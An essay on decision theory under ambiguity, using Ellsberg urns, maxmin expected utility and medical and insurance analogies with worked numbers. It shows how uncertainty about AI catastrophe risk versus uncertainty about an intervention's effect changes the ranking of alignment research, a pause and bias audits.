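# Ambiguity about the hazard and ambiguity about the effect of AI risk interventions

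## The decision, and what ambiguity means in it

Measures against the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) compete for money, staff and political attention. A foundation with one budget, or a legislature with one free slot on its agenda, has to choose among them without knowing how large some of the risks are or how well the measures work. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers rules for such cases. One of the best known, maxmin, is a rule for cautious people. Which measure it favours depends on exactly what the decision-maker does not know, so it may not favour the one that guards against the worst danger, although it first appears to.

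Suppose the three candidates are alignment research, a pause and mandatory bias audits. Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they don't. If it succeeds, a very capable system becomes less likely to act against human interests in a way that nobody can stop. A pause is a law, treaty or agreement among companies that halts the training of systems more capable than today's. Its supporters hope that safety research and regulation will catch up in the time gained. Mandatory bias audits require an employer, lender or software vendor to have someone check whether a system treats groups of people differently, for instance by comparing the shares of women and men whom a hiring tool recommends. Supporters of audits hope that a firm that has to look at a disparity or publish it will fix the tool or drop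 it.

Alignment research and a pause mainly aim to prevent a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. This is a tail risk, meaning an outcome with a low or unknown probability and very large harm. Bias audits address a harm that already happens to individual job and loan applicants.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities are available, from a deeper uncertainty, where they are not. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage later argued that a person whose bets obey a few consistency conditions behaves as if she gave every event a probability. On that view, all uncertainty is risk. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) challenged this view with a thought experiment about two urns.

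Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn contains exactly 50 of each colour. The other may contain any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and the person betting knows nothing more about it. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour and nothing otherwise. With either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. But for both colours, they would rather bet on the known urn than on the unknown one.

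No assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is less than one half. By the same reasoning, she must think this of black too, but the two chances must add up to one. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the preferences either, since the prizes are the same in both urns.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, by asking people what they would do, but later experimenters found the same pattern under more careful conditions. He gave more weight to what people chose after reflection. Many, including Savage himself, stood by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. Others, including Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa felt the preference but distrusted it. A coin toss supports his distrust, because a person who is free to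 pick her colour can toss a coin to decide between red and black, and then she wins with a probability of exactly one half whatever the unknown urn contains. Ellsberg knew of this method, and his questions never allowed a free choice of both colour and urn.

Ambiguity means not knowing the probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are known, other things equal. For Ellsberg, ambiguity depended on the amount, type and reliability of a person's information and on how far her sources agree, so it can be high even when she has plenty of information. He expected to find it where people's expectations differ widely, and one of his examples was the results of research and development. Both descriptions fit the choice about AI. Informed people disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, and alignment research is a form of research and development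 whose chances of success can't be calculated from past frequencies.

### Scoring an option by its worst probability

Ambiguity is seldom complete ignorance. Ellsberg's second example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of red is exactly one third. The chance of black lies somewhere between zero and two thirds, and yellow takes up the rest. All the probability assignments of this form make up a set of priors, that is, all the probability assignments that a decision-maker is unwilling to exclude. (A prior is a probability assignment that someone holds before further evidence comes in.)

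The standard rule for choosing with such a set comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. For each option, the decision-maker works out the expected utility under every prior in the set. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. She keeps the lowest figure as the option's score and then picks the option with the highest score. In symbols, the score of an option f is

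V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C },

where u measures how good each outcome is, C is the set of priors and E_P is the average taken with the probabilities in P.

If a chooser measures utility in dollars and will not rule out any share of red balls between 30 and 70 per cent, a $100 bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn has an expected payoff between $30 and $70. Maxmin uses the lowest value, so the bet scores 30. The bet on black also scores 30, because its worst case is an urn with 70 per cent red. A bet on either colour from the known urn scores 50, so maxmin reproduces the preference for the known urn, which no single probability could explain. The two scores of 30 come from different priors because maxmin evaluates each option under the probabilities that are worst for that option, so it does not commit the chooser to a single pessimistic belief about the urn.

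A bet whose colour depends on the coin toss scores 50, although each of the two bets it combines scores only 30, because no share of red balls is bad for both. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow for such hedging. Under their uncertainty aversion axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They also weaken the classical independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both are mixed with any third option. They require this only when the third option is constant, since one that varies might hedge one of the pair but not the other.

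The table shows the consequence for the urn with three colours. It gives the scores of four $100 bets when the set of priors includes every possible mix of black and yellow.

| The bet pays on | Expected payoff across the set | Maxmin score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | 33.33 |
| Black | $0 to $66.67 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 | 33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | 66.67 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer red to black and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as these scores imply. Savage's axioms forbid this combination. Adding yellow to both sides of a comparison gives both the same extra chance of winning, so it should not change which side is better. Under maxmin it does change the ranking, because black and yellow together have a known chance although neither has one alone. The value of an option to a maxmin chooser therefore depends on the dangers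 she already faces. For example, someone who holds a ticket that pays on yellow has a score of 0. A second ticket on red would raise her score to 33.33, and a second ticket on black would raise it to 66.67, even though a ticket on black scores 0 by itself.

The "worst case" in this rule is the worst set of probabilities, not the worst outcome. Every bet above has a worst outcome of zero, so a rule based only on worst outcomes would rank them equally, as Ellsberg pointed out. The rule also doesn't specify how wide the set of probabilities should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if by maxmin over some set of priors. That set may be very wide, or it may contain a single prior, in which case maxmin is ordinary expected utility. Any claim that maxmin favours an option therefore depends on which probabilities belong in the set. In Ellsberg's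 own account, which was milder than maxmin, his subjects acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Softer rules such as α-maxmin, which also gives some weight to the highest expected utility, allow for this behaviour.

### The argument that caution favours work against catastrophe

Applied to AI, maxmin seems to give a quick answer. The argument runs as follows.

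1. Nobody knows the probability p of an AI catastrophe. Informed estimates differ so much that the set of priors has to contain high values of p as well as low ones.
2. Maxmin scores each option at the prior that is worst for it. Under every option some danger of catastrophe remains, so that prior is the one with the highest p in the set.
3. At so high a p, even a modest cut in the danger prevents more expected harm than bias audits could, because a catastrophe would harm so many people so badly.
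4. A cautious decision-maker should therefore pay for alignment research, or legislate for a pause, before she turns to audits.

Let q be the highest value of p in the set, L the harm of a catastrophe, e the fraction by which alignment research cuts p, and b the harm that audits would prevent. The budget pays for either research or audits, and we can leave out the present harm from biased systems because it affects both scores equally. Research then scores −q(1 − e)L and audits score −qL + b, so research wins whenever qeL is greater than b. A decision-maker who used a middling estimate of p would have the same inequality with a smaller number in place of q. Ambiguity about the danger therefore strengthens the case for research, and strengthens it more when the set includes higher values of p.

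This reasoning is sound given its assumptions. Humanity is in the same position as the holder of the yellow ticket. It is already exposed to a danger of unknown probability, and a maxmin chooser would place a high value on a remedy that works in exactly the cases where the danger is real. But the ticket on black is certain to pay if a black ball is drawn. The argument depends on an unstated assumption that the remedy comes with a similar guarantee, since it treats e as a known number greater than zero. Alignment research might produce methods that fail on the systems that matter, or help developers build more powerful systems sooner. A pause might give the lead to less careful developers. If e also has a range of possible values, the ranking can reverse.

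People also appeal to caution for the opposite conclusion. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) report in *On the desire to make a difference* that, in their experience, many donors would rather relieve poverty than reduce the risk of human extinction, even where reducing the risk does more good in expectation, and that these donors often cite risk aversion as the reason. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but the attitude is easy to recognise. Buchak (2023), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, describes a similar choice between a programme with a known, high probability of doing good and one with a very small or perhaps unknown probability of doing much more. The unknown probability here is that the programme succeeds, whereas in the argument from maxmin it is the probability of the danger. Two people who both call themselves averse to ambiguity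 can therefore disagree about what to fund because they have different unknowns in mind.

### How likely the harm is, and whether the measure reduces it

The first unknown, the hazard, is the harm that threatens if nothing more is done. Here it is mainly the probability p of an AI catastrophe. The second unknown, the effect of a measure, is the change in harm that the measure causes. When the measure acts on p, e is the proportion by which p falls. For example, if p is 10 per cent and e is 0.2, the measure lowers p to 8 per cent. The effect can also be zero, or negative if the measure backfires and raises the harm it was meant to reduce.

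A person can know a hazard well but not the effect of an intervention, or the reverse. A man who has slept badly three nights a week for years, and has kept a diary of it, knows his hazard almost exactly, but he does not know whether a new herbal tea would improve his sleep or make it worse. He needs a trial of the tea, and better figures on insomnia would not help him. A student who has just moved to a new town has no idea how often thieves take bicycles from her street, but she knows that they will not take hers from the street if she carries it up to her room every evening. Better crime figures would help her decide whether carrying it upstairs is worth the trouble.

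Bias audits resemble the tea more than the bicycle. Researchers with access to a hiring tool can count how often it passes over qualified applicants from one group, so the hazard can at least be measured. Those counts alone don't show whether a law requiring audits changes them. For alignment research and a pause, both the hazard and the effect are in doubt. We have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and we can't compare this world with one that lacks the research or the pause. If forecasters came to agree on the probability of catastrophe, that would narrow the range for p but not the range for e.

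## Why doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy pull in opposite directions

Doctors are often unsure about either the diagnosis or the treatment, but not both. A patient's symptoms may fit several diseases, one of which has a well-tried cure, or the disease may be certain but the only drug for it new. *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) shows that ambiguity aversion makes a decision-maker more willing to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous and less willing when the effect of the treatment is ambiguous. Here the illness is the hazard and the treatment is the intervention, so doubt about the hazard favours acting and doubt about the intervention's effect favours holding back.

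### Why the doctor treats in one case and waits in the other

The first case is an unclear diagnosis, illustrated with invented numbers. The treatment helps a patient who has the disease and does some harm to one who doesn't. The table gives the utility of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | The patient is ill | The patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 90 |
| Don't treat | 20 | 100 |

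Treatment is the better choice if the chance of illness is above 20 per cent. Suppose the doctor's best estimate is 15 per cent, but she thinks it could be anywhere from 5 to 25 per cent. The expected utilities are then as follows.

| Chance of illness | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5 | 96 |
| 15% | 85.5 | 88 |
| 25% | 82.5 | 80 |

A doctor who relies on her best estimate sends the patient home, since 88 is more than 85.5. A maxmin doctor compares the lowest figure in each column and treats, since 82.5 is more than 80. Raising the probability of illness by ten percentage points lowers the figure for an untreated patient by 8 but for a treated one by only 3, so pessimism about the diagnosis counts more against doing nothing than against treating.

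Now suppose that the patient certainly has the disease and the drug is new. Without the drug, his utility stays at 20. If the drug works it rises to 60, and if the drug fails it drops to 10 because of the side effects. The doctor's best estimate of the failure rate is 70 per cent, with a range of 50 to 90 per cent. At 70 per cent the drug has an expected utility of 25, so a doctor who trusts her estimate prescribes it. At 90 per cent it has an expected utility of 15, so a maxmin doctor does not. Pessimism about the failure rate can only lower the value of treating, and it doesn't change the value of leaving the patient untreated.

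The same rule produces both results. When one quantity is unknown and no option improves as it rises, ambiguity aversion favours the option that depends on it least. Treatment protects the patient if he is ill, so his prospects depend less on the chance of illness. But treatment also makes his prospects depend on the chance that the drug fails.

The main article derives its results from the smooth ambiguity model, in which the decision-maker assigns a probability to each prior and then gives the bad priors more weight than those probabilities would justify. A supplementary note, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, shows that the results also hold under three other rules. The first is maxmin, where the doctor uses the highest probability of illness or the highest failure rate. It is the limit of a version of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion grows without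 bound. Under the second, α-maxmin, she uses α times the highest probability plus (1 − α) times the lowest. In the example above, once α passes 0.75, the doctor with the unclear diagnosis starts to treat and the doctor with the new drug stops prescribing it. The third rule, contraction expected utility, mixes the highest probability with the average instead of the lowest. Both doctors then change their decisions when the highest probability gets half the weight, so even mild caution can move them in opposite directions.

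### A vaccine that doubt about the disease can make less attractive

The effect of ambiguity is harder to analyse for prevention than for cure. Courbage and Peter (2021), in *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, extended the analysis to a healthy person deciding whether to have a vaccine that lowers her chance of falling ill but may cause side effects. Using α-maxmin, they found that ambiguity about how well the vaccine works, or how often it has side effects, always lowers take-up among ambiguity-averse people, just as in the doctor's case. Ambiguity about the chance of catching the disease can either raise or lower take-up.

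This second result comes from two features of the model. First, the vaccine lowers the chance of illness by a fixed number of percentage points, so its benefit is the same in a bad epidemic as in a mild one. Second, the side effects may do more or less harm to a person who later catches the disease than to one who stays healthy. Courbage and Peter express this through a person's attitude to health risks and to the combination of poor health with low consumption. A higher chance of disease makes vaccination less attractive to someone who dislikes suffering several misfortunes at once, because the side effects are then more likely to come on top of an illness.

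Suppose good health is worth 100 and illness 60, and a vaccine lowers the chance of illness by 10 percentage points, a benefit worth 4. The vaccine also has a 50 per cent chance of causing side effects, which take away 4 from a healthy person and 12 from a sick one. If the chance of illness without the vaccine is 50 per cent, vaccination gives 80.4 and refusal gives 80. If it is 70 per cent, vaccination gives 71.6 and refusal gives 72. A person whose best estimate is 50 per cent, but who can't rule out 70, would accept the vaccine on her best estimate and refuse it under maxmin. If we swap the two side-effect figures, so that side effects are worse for the healthy than for the sick, she would refuse on her best estimate and accept under maxmin.

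This is the doctor's rule again. In the original example, ten more points of danger make an unvaccinated person worse off by 4 and a vaccinated one by 4.4, so the unknown chance matters slightly more to her if she is vaccinated. That small difference would disappear if the vaccine removed a fixed proportion of the risk, which is how people usually describe a vaccine's efficacy. A vaccine that cut the risk by a fifth would remove 10 points at 50 per cent but 14 points at 70 per cent. With the original side effects, it would be worth having at both figures, and by a wider margin at 70. The surprising result therefore requires side effects whose harm depends a good deal on whether she falls ill, and a benefit that does not grow much with the danger.

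In Courbage and Peter's model, doubt about how severe the disease would be mostly encourages vaccination, especially when side effects are rare, although there are exceptions. Courbage and Peter conclude that better information about a vaccine always makes ambiguity-averse people more willing to have it, but better information about the disease may make some of them less willing. Similarly, forecasters who persuaded a cautious foundation to drop the highest values of p from its set would weaken its case for alignment research.

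### Spending money to make a loss less likely

Treatment and vaccination are yes-or-no choices, but a foundation also has to decide how much to spend. Economists call spending self-protection if it lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance if it makes the loss smaller. Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower spending on self-protection, depending on what that spending is assumed to achieve. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion raises it. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found conditions under which ambiguity aversion lowers it.

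Suppose a woman has £10,000 in her house, of which a burglar would take £8,000. A better lock costs £80 and lowers the chance of a burglary by one percentage point, whatever that chance is. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so each pound matters more to her the poorer she is. The lock is worth buying if the chance of a burglary is below about 26 per cent. Above that, she is too likely to be left with only £2,000, when the £80 would matter much more to her. If her best estimate is 20 per cent and her range goes up to 30, she won't buy the lock if she is ambiguity-averse in the maxmin sense, because she will choose as if the chance were 30 per cent.

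A different lock stops one burglary in twenty. If the chance of burglary is 20 per cent, this lock reduces it by the same one percentage point, but if the chance is 30 per cent, it reduces it by one and a half points. The extra half point outweighs the greater pain of paying, so a maxmin chooser buys this lock and values it more than she would if she were sure the chance was 20 per cent. This is Snow's case, in which spending cuts the probability by the same proportion in every scenario.

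Alary and colleagues proved their result for spending that removes the same number of percentage points in every scenario. The result also requires that the ambiguity concern the probability of one particular state of the world, with clear odds among the other states. The person's aversion to risk must decline as she gets richer, and an extra pound must matter more to her in the ambiguous state than it does on average in the others. This last condition holds automatically if the only possible outcomes are a loss and no loss. They also showed that the effect gets stronger if spending removes fewer points in the more dangerous scenarios. They found the opposite effect for self-insurance, which is spending that reduces the size of the loss. Where the ambiguous state is clearly worse than the others, ambiguity aversion raises this spending because it brings the good and bad scenarios closer together.

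Timing also matters. In these models the person pays for prevention in the same period as the loss, so in the bad state she pays when she is poorer. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger 2014) puts the effort and the loss in separate periods. In its example, a young man can take up a sport now to lower his risk of a heart attack when he is old. He knows the burden of the effort today, so ambiguity affects only the benefit. If the effort lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, a maxmin chooser and someone indifferent to ambiguity make the same effort. If it lowers the risk by the same proportion, ambiguity aversion raises the effort. Outside maxmin, Berger's general result also requires what he calls ambiguity prudence, roughly that a person's aversion to ambiguity does not increase as her prospects improve.

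The table sets out how a maxmin chooser's spending compares with that of someone who uses average probabilities, when there are only two outcomes.

| How the spending lowers the probability of the loss | She pays in the same period as the loss | She pays beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| By the same number of points in every scenario | Less | The same |
| By the same proportion in every scenario | More | More |
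| By fewer points in the more dangerous scenarios | Less | Less |

A foundation that pays for alignment research spends the money years before any catastrophe, so the right-hand column fits it better. The effect of caution then depends on whether research removes more points of probability in the worlds where the danger is greater. That was true by assumption in the argument that caution favours research, because e, the proportion by which p falls, was the same in every world.

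A remedy may work less well when the danger is greater. For example, p might be 5 per cent if making AI systems safe is fairly easy and 60 per cent if it is very hard. More research might cut p to 1 per cent in the easy case but only to 59 per cent in the hard one. A maxmin chooser would then value the research at one percentage point, the lower of the two gains, while someone who gave the two cases equal weight would value it at two and a half. The effect of research is known in each case, so the maxmin chooser's lower valuation comes from ambiguity about the danger. A high value of p strengthens the cautious case for a remedy only if the remedy still works when the problem is hard.

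### Work against catastrophe that may be unnecessary or may not be enough

The same contrast arises when the possible loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. In an unpublished 2018 manuscript, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed an altruist's choice between working to prevent such a catastrophe and working on projects that help people soon. The preventive work could make no difference either because no catastrophe was coming, so the work was unnecessary, or because the catastrophe happens anyway, so the work was insufficient. Two small models isolate these possibilities. In both, a good long-term future is worth 100 and the near-term projects add 1.

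In one model the work is certain to succeed, but nobody knows whether the world needs it.

| | A catastrophe was coming | No catastrophe was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term projects | 1 | 101 |
| Work against catastrophe | 100 | 100 |

In the other, a catastrophe is certain unless she does the work, and nobody knows whether the work will succeed.

| | The work succeeds | The work fails |
|---|---|---|
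| Near-term projects | 1 | 1 |
| Work against catastrophe | 100 | 0 |

If the altruist can't rule out any probability, maxmin compares the lowest number in each row. It favours the work against catastrophe by 100 to 1 when success is guaranteed, and the near-term projects by 1 to 0 when catastrophe is guaranteed. If she can rule out some probabilities, the choice depends on those that remain. When success is certain, maxmin favours the work against catastrophe as long as the highest probability of catastrophe in her set is above 1 per cent. When catastrophe is certain, it favours that work only if the lowest probability of success is above 1 per cent. Suppose she gives the unknown probability a range from 0.1 to 20 per cent in each model. Maxmin then favours the work against catastrophe if the range describes the danger, and the near-term projects if it describes her chance of success.

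Nobody can be sure that work on existential risk will be enough, but this doesn't show that the model with guaranteed catastrophe is closer to the truth, or that ambiguity aversion therefore tends to discourage such work. The model also assumes that humanity is doomed unless this one person acts, which hardly anyone believes, and doubt about whether the work is sufficient gives us no reason to be confident that it is necessary. The claim that some measures surely reduce some risks doesn't support the model either, because if we knew that, we would know something about the effect, which this model leaves open.

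The ranking can reverse depending on which probability the altruist doesn't know, even if catastrophe isn't certain and success isn't guaranteed. Suppose she knows that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but is unsure about her chance of success. Near-term projects then have an expected value of 91. Work against catastrophe has an expected value of 90 plus a tenth of its percentage chance of success, so it ranks higher only if the lowest chance of success in her set is above 10 per cent. That threshold is higher than when catastrophe is certain. Now suppose she knows that her work has an even chance of success, but is unsure about the danger. The work then ranks higher if the highest probability of catastrophe in her set is above 2 per cent.

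The claim about realism is best read more narrowly. For many kinds of work on existential risk, the worst credible chance of success is very low, which is enough for them to do badly under maxmin, whether or not a catastrophe is otherwise certain. High stakes are only a limited defence. In the model with guaranteed catastrophe, if a good future were worth a million times as much as the near-term projects, the work would need a lowest chance of success of just over one in a million to be preferred under maxmin. But if the set of credible chances includes zero, no value of the future is large enough. Anyone choosing between real measures is unsure about both the danger and the remedy, so she has to work out which combination is worst for each option.

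### Whether people choose this way

These results describe what an ambiguity-averse person would do if she followed a particular rule. Experiments give some support to the results about the hazard, though people rarely follow maxmin itself. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, gave 82 students at the University of York £10 each and told them that they might lose it all. The students bid in an auction for complete protection, which for some reduced the probability of the loss to zero and for others, equivalently, reduced its size to zero. Each student faced loss probabilities of 3, 20, 50 and 80 per cent, once with exact odds and once with vague ones. Depending on the group, the vague odds were an uncertain best estimate, a range such as 5 to 35 per cent, or a list of four possible figures.

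For students who bid to remove the probability of loss, the average ratio of the bid under vague odds to the bid under exact odds ranged from 1.01 to 2.25 across twelve comparisons. The diagnosis result predicts ratios above one for a remedy that certainly works. But among those who bid to remove the size of the loss, four of the twelve average ratios were below one, and in most conditions the difference between the two sets of bids was not statistically significant. Each group facing a given kind of vagueness had only 8 to 15 members, so a single bidder could change the average considerably. Only two students bid close to the highest expected loss, as maxmin would require. Seventeen behaved as if vagueness made no difference, and 27, about a third, disliked vagueness when the loss was unlikely and welcomed it when the loss was likely.

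Rare losses with larger stakes are closer to catastrophe. In an insurance experiment with very small probabilities of loss, *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2011) reports that many people would pay nothing for cover, whether the odds were exact or ambiguous. But fewer people refused to pay when the odds were ambiguous, and those who would pay offered more. A thousandfold increase in the ambiguous probability had almost no effect on what people would pay, and worry explained their offers much better than their estimates of the probability did. People reacted to ambiguity in the direction the theory predicts, but they can hardly have been calculating an expected utility at the worst probability. *Ambiguity preferences for health* (Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2018) also found that people were more pessimistic under ambiguity than under known odds when they stood to lose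 health, but not when they stood to gain it.

There is less evidence for the prediction that doubt about a remedy counts against using it. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, a study of Dutch health insurance, describes an earlier experiment by Ritov and Baron on vaccinating children. The vaccine lowered the risk of dying from a disease but could itself do harm. Ritov and Baron found ambiguity aversion when people lacked information about that harm, which fits the prediction.

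Messages about a real pandemic had weaker effects. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an online experiment with about 1,500 people, compared messages that described scientific uncertainty with one that didn't. Readers of the plain message about uncertainty worried more than the control group. Their intentions to be vaccinated did not differ significantly in the overall test, although a comparison planned in advance showed higher intentions. That increase would be expected if readers' doubts were mainly about the disease, but it was small.

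A direct test would give some people a known hazard with a doubtful remedy, and others a doubtful hazard with a known remedy, and compare how much each group would pay. None of these experiments did that. In the York auctions the protection always worked, and in the vaccination study the doubt was about side effects.

How someone describes the doubt also matters, even when the different descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Cornand, Erazo Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *On the robustness of higher order attitudes to ambiguity framing*, asked 209 students in Lyon to choose between bets with exact and with vague odds. In a typical pair, one bet gave an even chance of €30 or nothing, and the other a chance anywhere from zero to one. For half of the choices on ambiguity aversion, the vague figure was the chance of the good outcome, and for the other half, the chance of the bad one. Because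 the two chances add up to one, both descriptions carry the same information.

Out of five choices, the students took the bet with exact odds 2.56 times on average when the vagueness was about the good outcome, no different from chance, and 2.81 times when it was about the bad outcome. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it came mostly from students who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. The 28 students who got none of them right took the exact odds 1.89 times when the vagueness was about the good outcome and 3.14 times when it was about the bad one. For the 89 who got all three right, the figures were 2.85 and 2.79. A campaigner can describe the same doubt about alignment research as an unknown chance that it works or an unknown chance that it fails. If people respond to that doubt as the Lyon students did, the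 second description will put more of them off.

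## Working out the maxmin choice when both are unknown

Berger and colleagues showed for doctors that ambiguity about the danger favours a remedy, while ambiguity about the remedy's effect counts against it. Someone choosing between alignment research and bias audits faces both, so under maxmin she has to combine the highest probability of catastrophe with the lowest effect of the research. Which ambiguity outweighs the other depends on the numbers, and a small example is enough to find the condition.

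### The example

A foundation director has money for one grant. She can fund a programme of alignment research or a set of bias audits, or leave the money unspent. The numbers below were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real danger or of a real programme.

- A catastrophe costs L = 1,000,000 units of harm.
- The probability p of a catastrophe, if nothing more is done, lies anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20.
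- The research multiplies p by (1 − e), so an effect of e = 0.04 lowers p by 4 per cent of its value.
- The audits save b = 500 units for certain and leave p as it is.
- Unspent money does no good.

The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of L to b matters, and here it is 2,000 to 1. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is far worse can use a larger L without changing the maxmin choice in any of the three cases that follow. The same formulas would fit a pause, with its own range for e.

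### Three ranges for the effect

The cases differ only in what the director knows about e. In the first, she knows that e is 0.04. In the second, the research might achieve nothing, and e lies between 0 and 0.08. In the third, the research might backfire, and e lies between −0.02 and 0.10. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0.04. The table gives each option's maxmin score, which is its expected utility under the worst combination of p and e.

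| What she knows about e | Research | Audits | Nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known effect: 0.04 | −192,000 | −199,500 | −200,000 | Research wins by 7,500 |
| Possible failure: 0 to 0.08 | −200,000 | −199,500 | −200,000 | Audits win by 500 |
| Possible backfire: −0.02 to 0.10 | −204,000 | −199,500 | −200,000 | Audits win by 4,500 |

With a known effect, research lowers the highest danger from 0.20 to 0.192, which saves 8,000 units. Audits save 500, so research saves 7,500 more. If the director had used the midpoint of her range for p, 0.105, research would have saved 4,200 units, only 3,700 more than audits. Her caution about the danger roughly doubles the advantage of research, as we would expect from the argument for work against catastrophe.

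Even here, the audits save more than research if p is 0.01 (500 units compared with 400). This doesn't change a maxmin chooser's decision, because she compares the grants by their worst outcomes, and both have their worst outcome when p is 0.20.

When research might fail, its worst case is that the danger is 0.20 and stays there. Research then scores the same as doing nothing. This is harsh, since research is no worse at any point in her set and better at almost every point. A director who broke ties in favour of the option that might help would choose research over doing nothing. She would still choose audits over research, because audits score 500 higher.

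When research might backfire, its worst case raises the danger from 0.20 to 0.204, a loss of 4,000 units, so doing nothing also beats research. But if the director had used the midpoint of both ranges, she would have valued research at 4,200 units in all three cases and never chosen audits.

### The condition for a reversal

The danger that remains after the research is p(1 − e). It grows as p grows, and it shrinks as e grows. If any p in the range can go with any e, the worst combination for the research is therefore the highest p with the lowest e. For the audits it is the highest p with the lowest b. The harm to expect if nobody does anything still cancels out of the comparison, as it does when the effect is known, so research wins only if

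(highest p) × (lowest e) × L > lowest b.

In the example, the left side is 200,000 times the lowest effect and the right side is 500, so the break-even value for the lowest effect is 0.0025. That value would fall to 0.001 if the highest p were 0.50 and rise to 0.01 if it were 0.05.

The threshold is only a sixteenth of the average effect in the three cases, so the director can doubt the research a good deal and still fund it, as long as she is sure that it does a little good. Suppose she can choose between two research programmes, one with an effect between 0 and 0.08 and the other with a known effect of 0.003. She should turn down the first, although its average effect is more than ten times as large. At the highest p, the second saves 600 units, which is 100 more than the audits save. The first could have no effect and so save 500 units fewer than the audits, and this would still be true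 if the upper end of its range for e were 0.9.

In this condition, the highest p and L both multiply the lowest effect, so the result of raising the stakes depends on that effect's sign. If the lowest effect is positive, a large enough L always makes research the winner. If it is zero, the left side is zero for every L, and the audits win by 500 whether L is a million units or a billion. If it is negative, raising L makes research look worse. With a lowest effect of −0.02, research loses by 4,500 units when L is a million and by 4,000,500 when L is a billion.

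The same goes for the probability. If forecasters persuaded the director that p might be as high as 0.50, research with a known effect of 0.04 would win by 19,500 instead of 7,500. But if the research might backfire, it would lose by 10,500 instead of 4,500. So arguing that the danger may be greater than people think helps the case for research only with an audience that already accepts that research does some good. The same argument gives a maxmin chooser who is unsure of this a reason to avoid research.

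The right side of the condition uses the lowest b because uncertainty about audits should be treated the same way as uncertainty about research. The example favors audits by making their benefit certain. If the audits might save anything from 0 to 1,000 units, they would score −200,000, the same as doing nothing, and any research with a lowest effect above zero would beat them. If they might do harm, say with b between −200 and 1,200, they would lose by 200 even to research that might achieve nothing. Audits win two of the three cases because their effect is known, not because they address bias. Later sections take up the evidence on how well the effects of real audits and real research are known.

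### Research that removes a fixed number of percentage points

So far the research has removed a fixed share of the danger, so it has lowered p by more percentage points where p is high. Suppose instead that it lowers p by 0.42 percentage points whatever p is, which is what a 4 per cent cut amounts to at the midpoint of the range. At the highest p, the danger falls from 0.20 to 0.1958, and research saves 4,200 units, 3,700 more than the audits.

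That margin is the one the director would have got from the midpoint, and it would be the same if the highest p were 0.05 or 0.50. Writing d for the reduction in probability, research wins if

(lowest d) × L > lowest b,

and p does not appear. Ambiguity about the danger drops out, as it did for the young man in Berger's example, so it can no longer help the research.

Berger explains the difference between proportional and fixed reductions by their effect on the width of the range. A 4 per cent cut changes a range of 0.01 to 0.20 into one of 0.0096 to 0.192, which is 0.76 percentage points narrower. The top of the range falls by 0.38 points more than the middle does, which is worth 3,800 units if a catastrophe is valued at a million. A maxmin chooser therefore credits the proportional cut with 8,000 units, although it saves only 4,200 at the midpoint. A fixed reduction lowers the whole range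 without narrowing it, so a maxmin chooser credits it with no more than it saves at the midpoint.

Berger thinks it natural in many situations that prevention narrows the range. For AI, whether it does depends on how the research is supposed to work. A method that developers apply to every dangerous system they train might prevent a certain share of failures, so it would prevent more failures if there were more to prevent. Other research might close off one particular route to catastrophe. If the director knows roughly how much that route contributes to the risk and is unsure only about the other routes, the research lowers the risk by a nearly fixed number of percentage points.

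Doubt about the effect matters just as much under a fixed reduction. If we translate the backfire case in the same way, d lies between −0.21 and 1.05 percentage points. At the lower end, research has a value of −2,100 units and loses to the audits by 2,600. The loss is smaller than the 4,500 under proportional effects because a high p no longer magnifies the backfire either. Research breaks even with the audits when the lowest d is 0.05 percentage points.

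### Research that adds to the danger from another side

Safety research can also make AI systems more powerful, or bring forward their release. This is called a capabilities spillover. One could count it as part of e, and that would be right if the spillover made every existing danger worse in proportion. But it may create a danger that wasn't there before, for instance by making a new kind of system practical. It then adds something to the probability even where p was low. Let s be the amount it adds. The danger that remains is p(1 − e) + s, and research wins only if

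((highest p) × (lowest e) − highest s) × L > lowest b.

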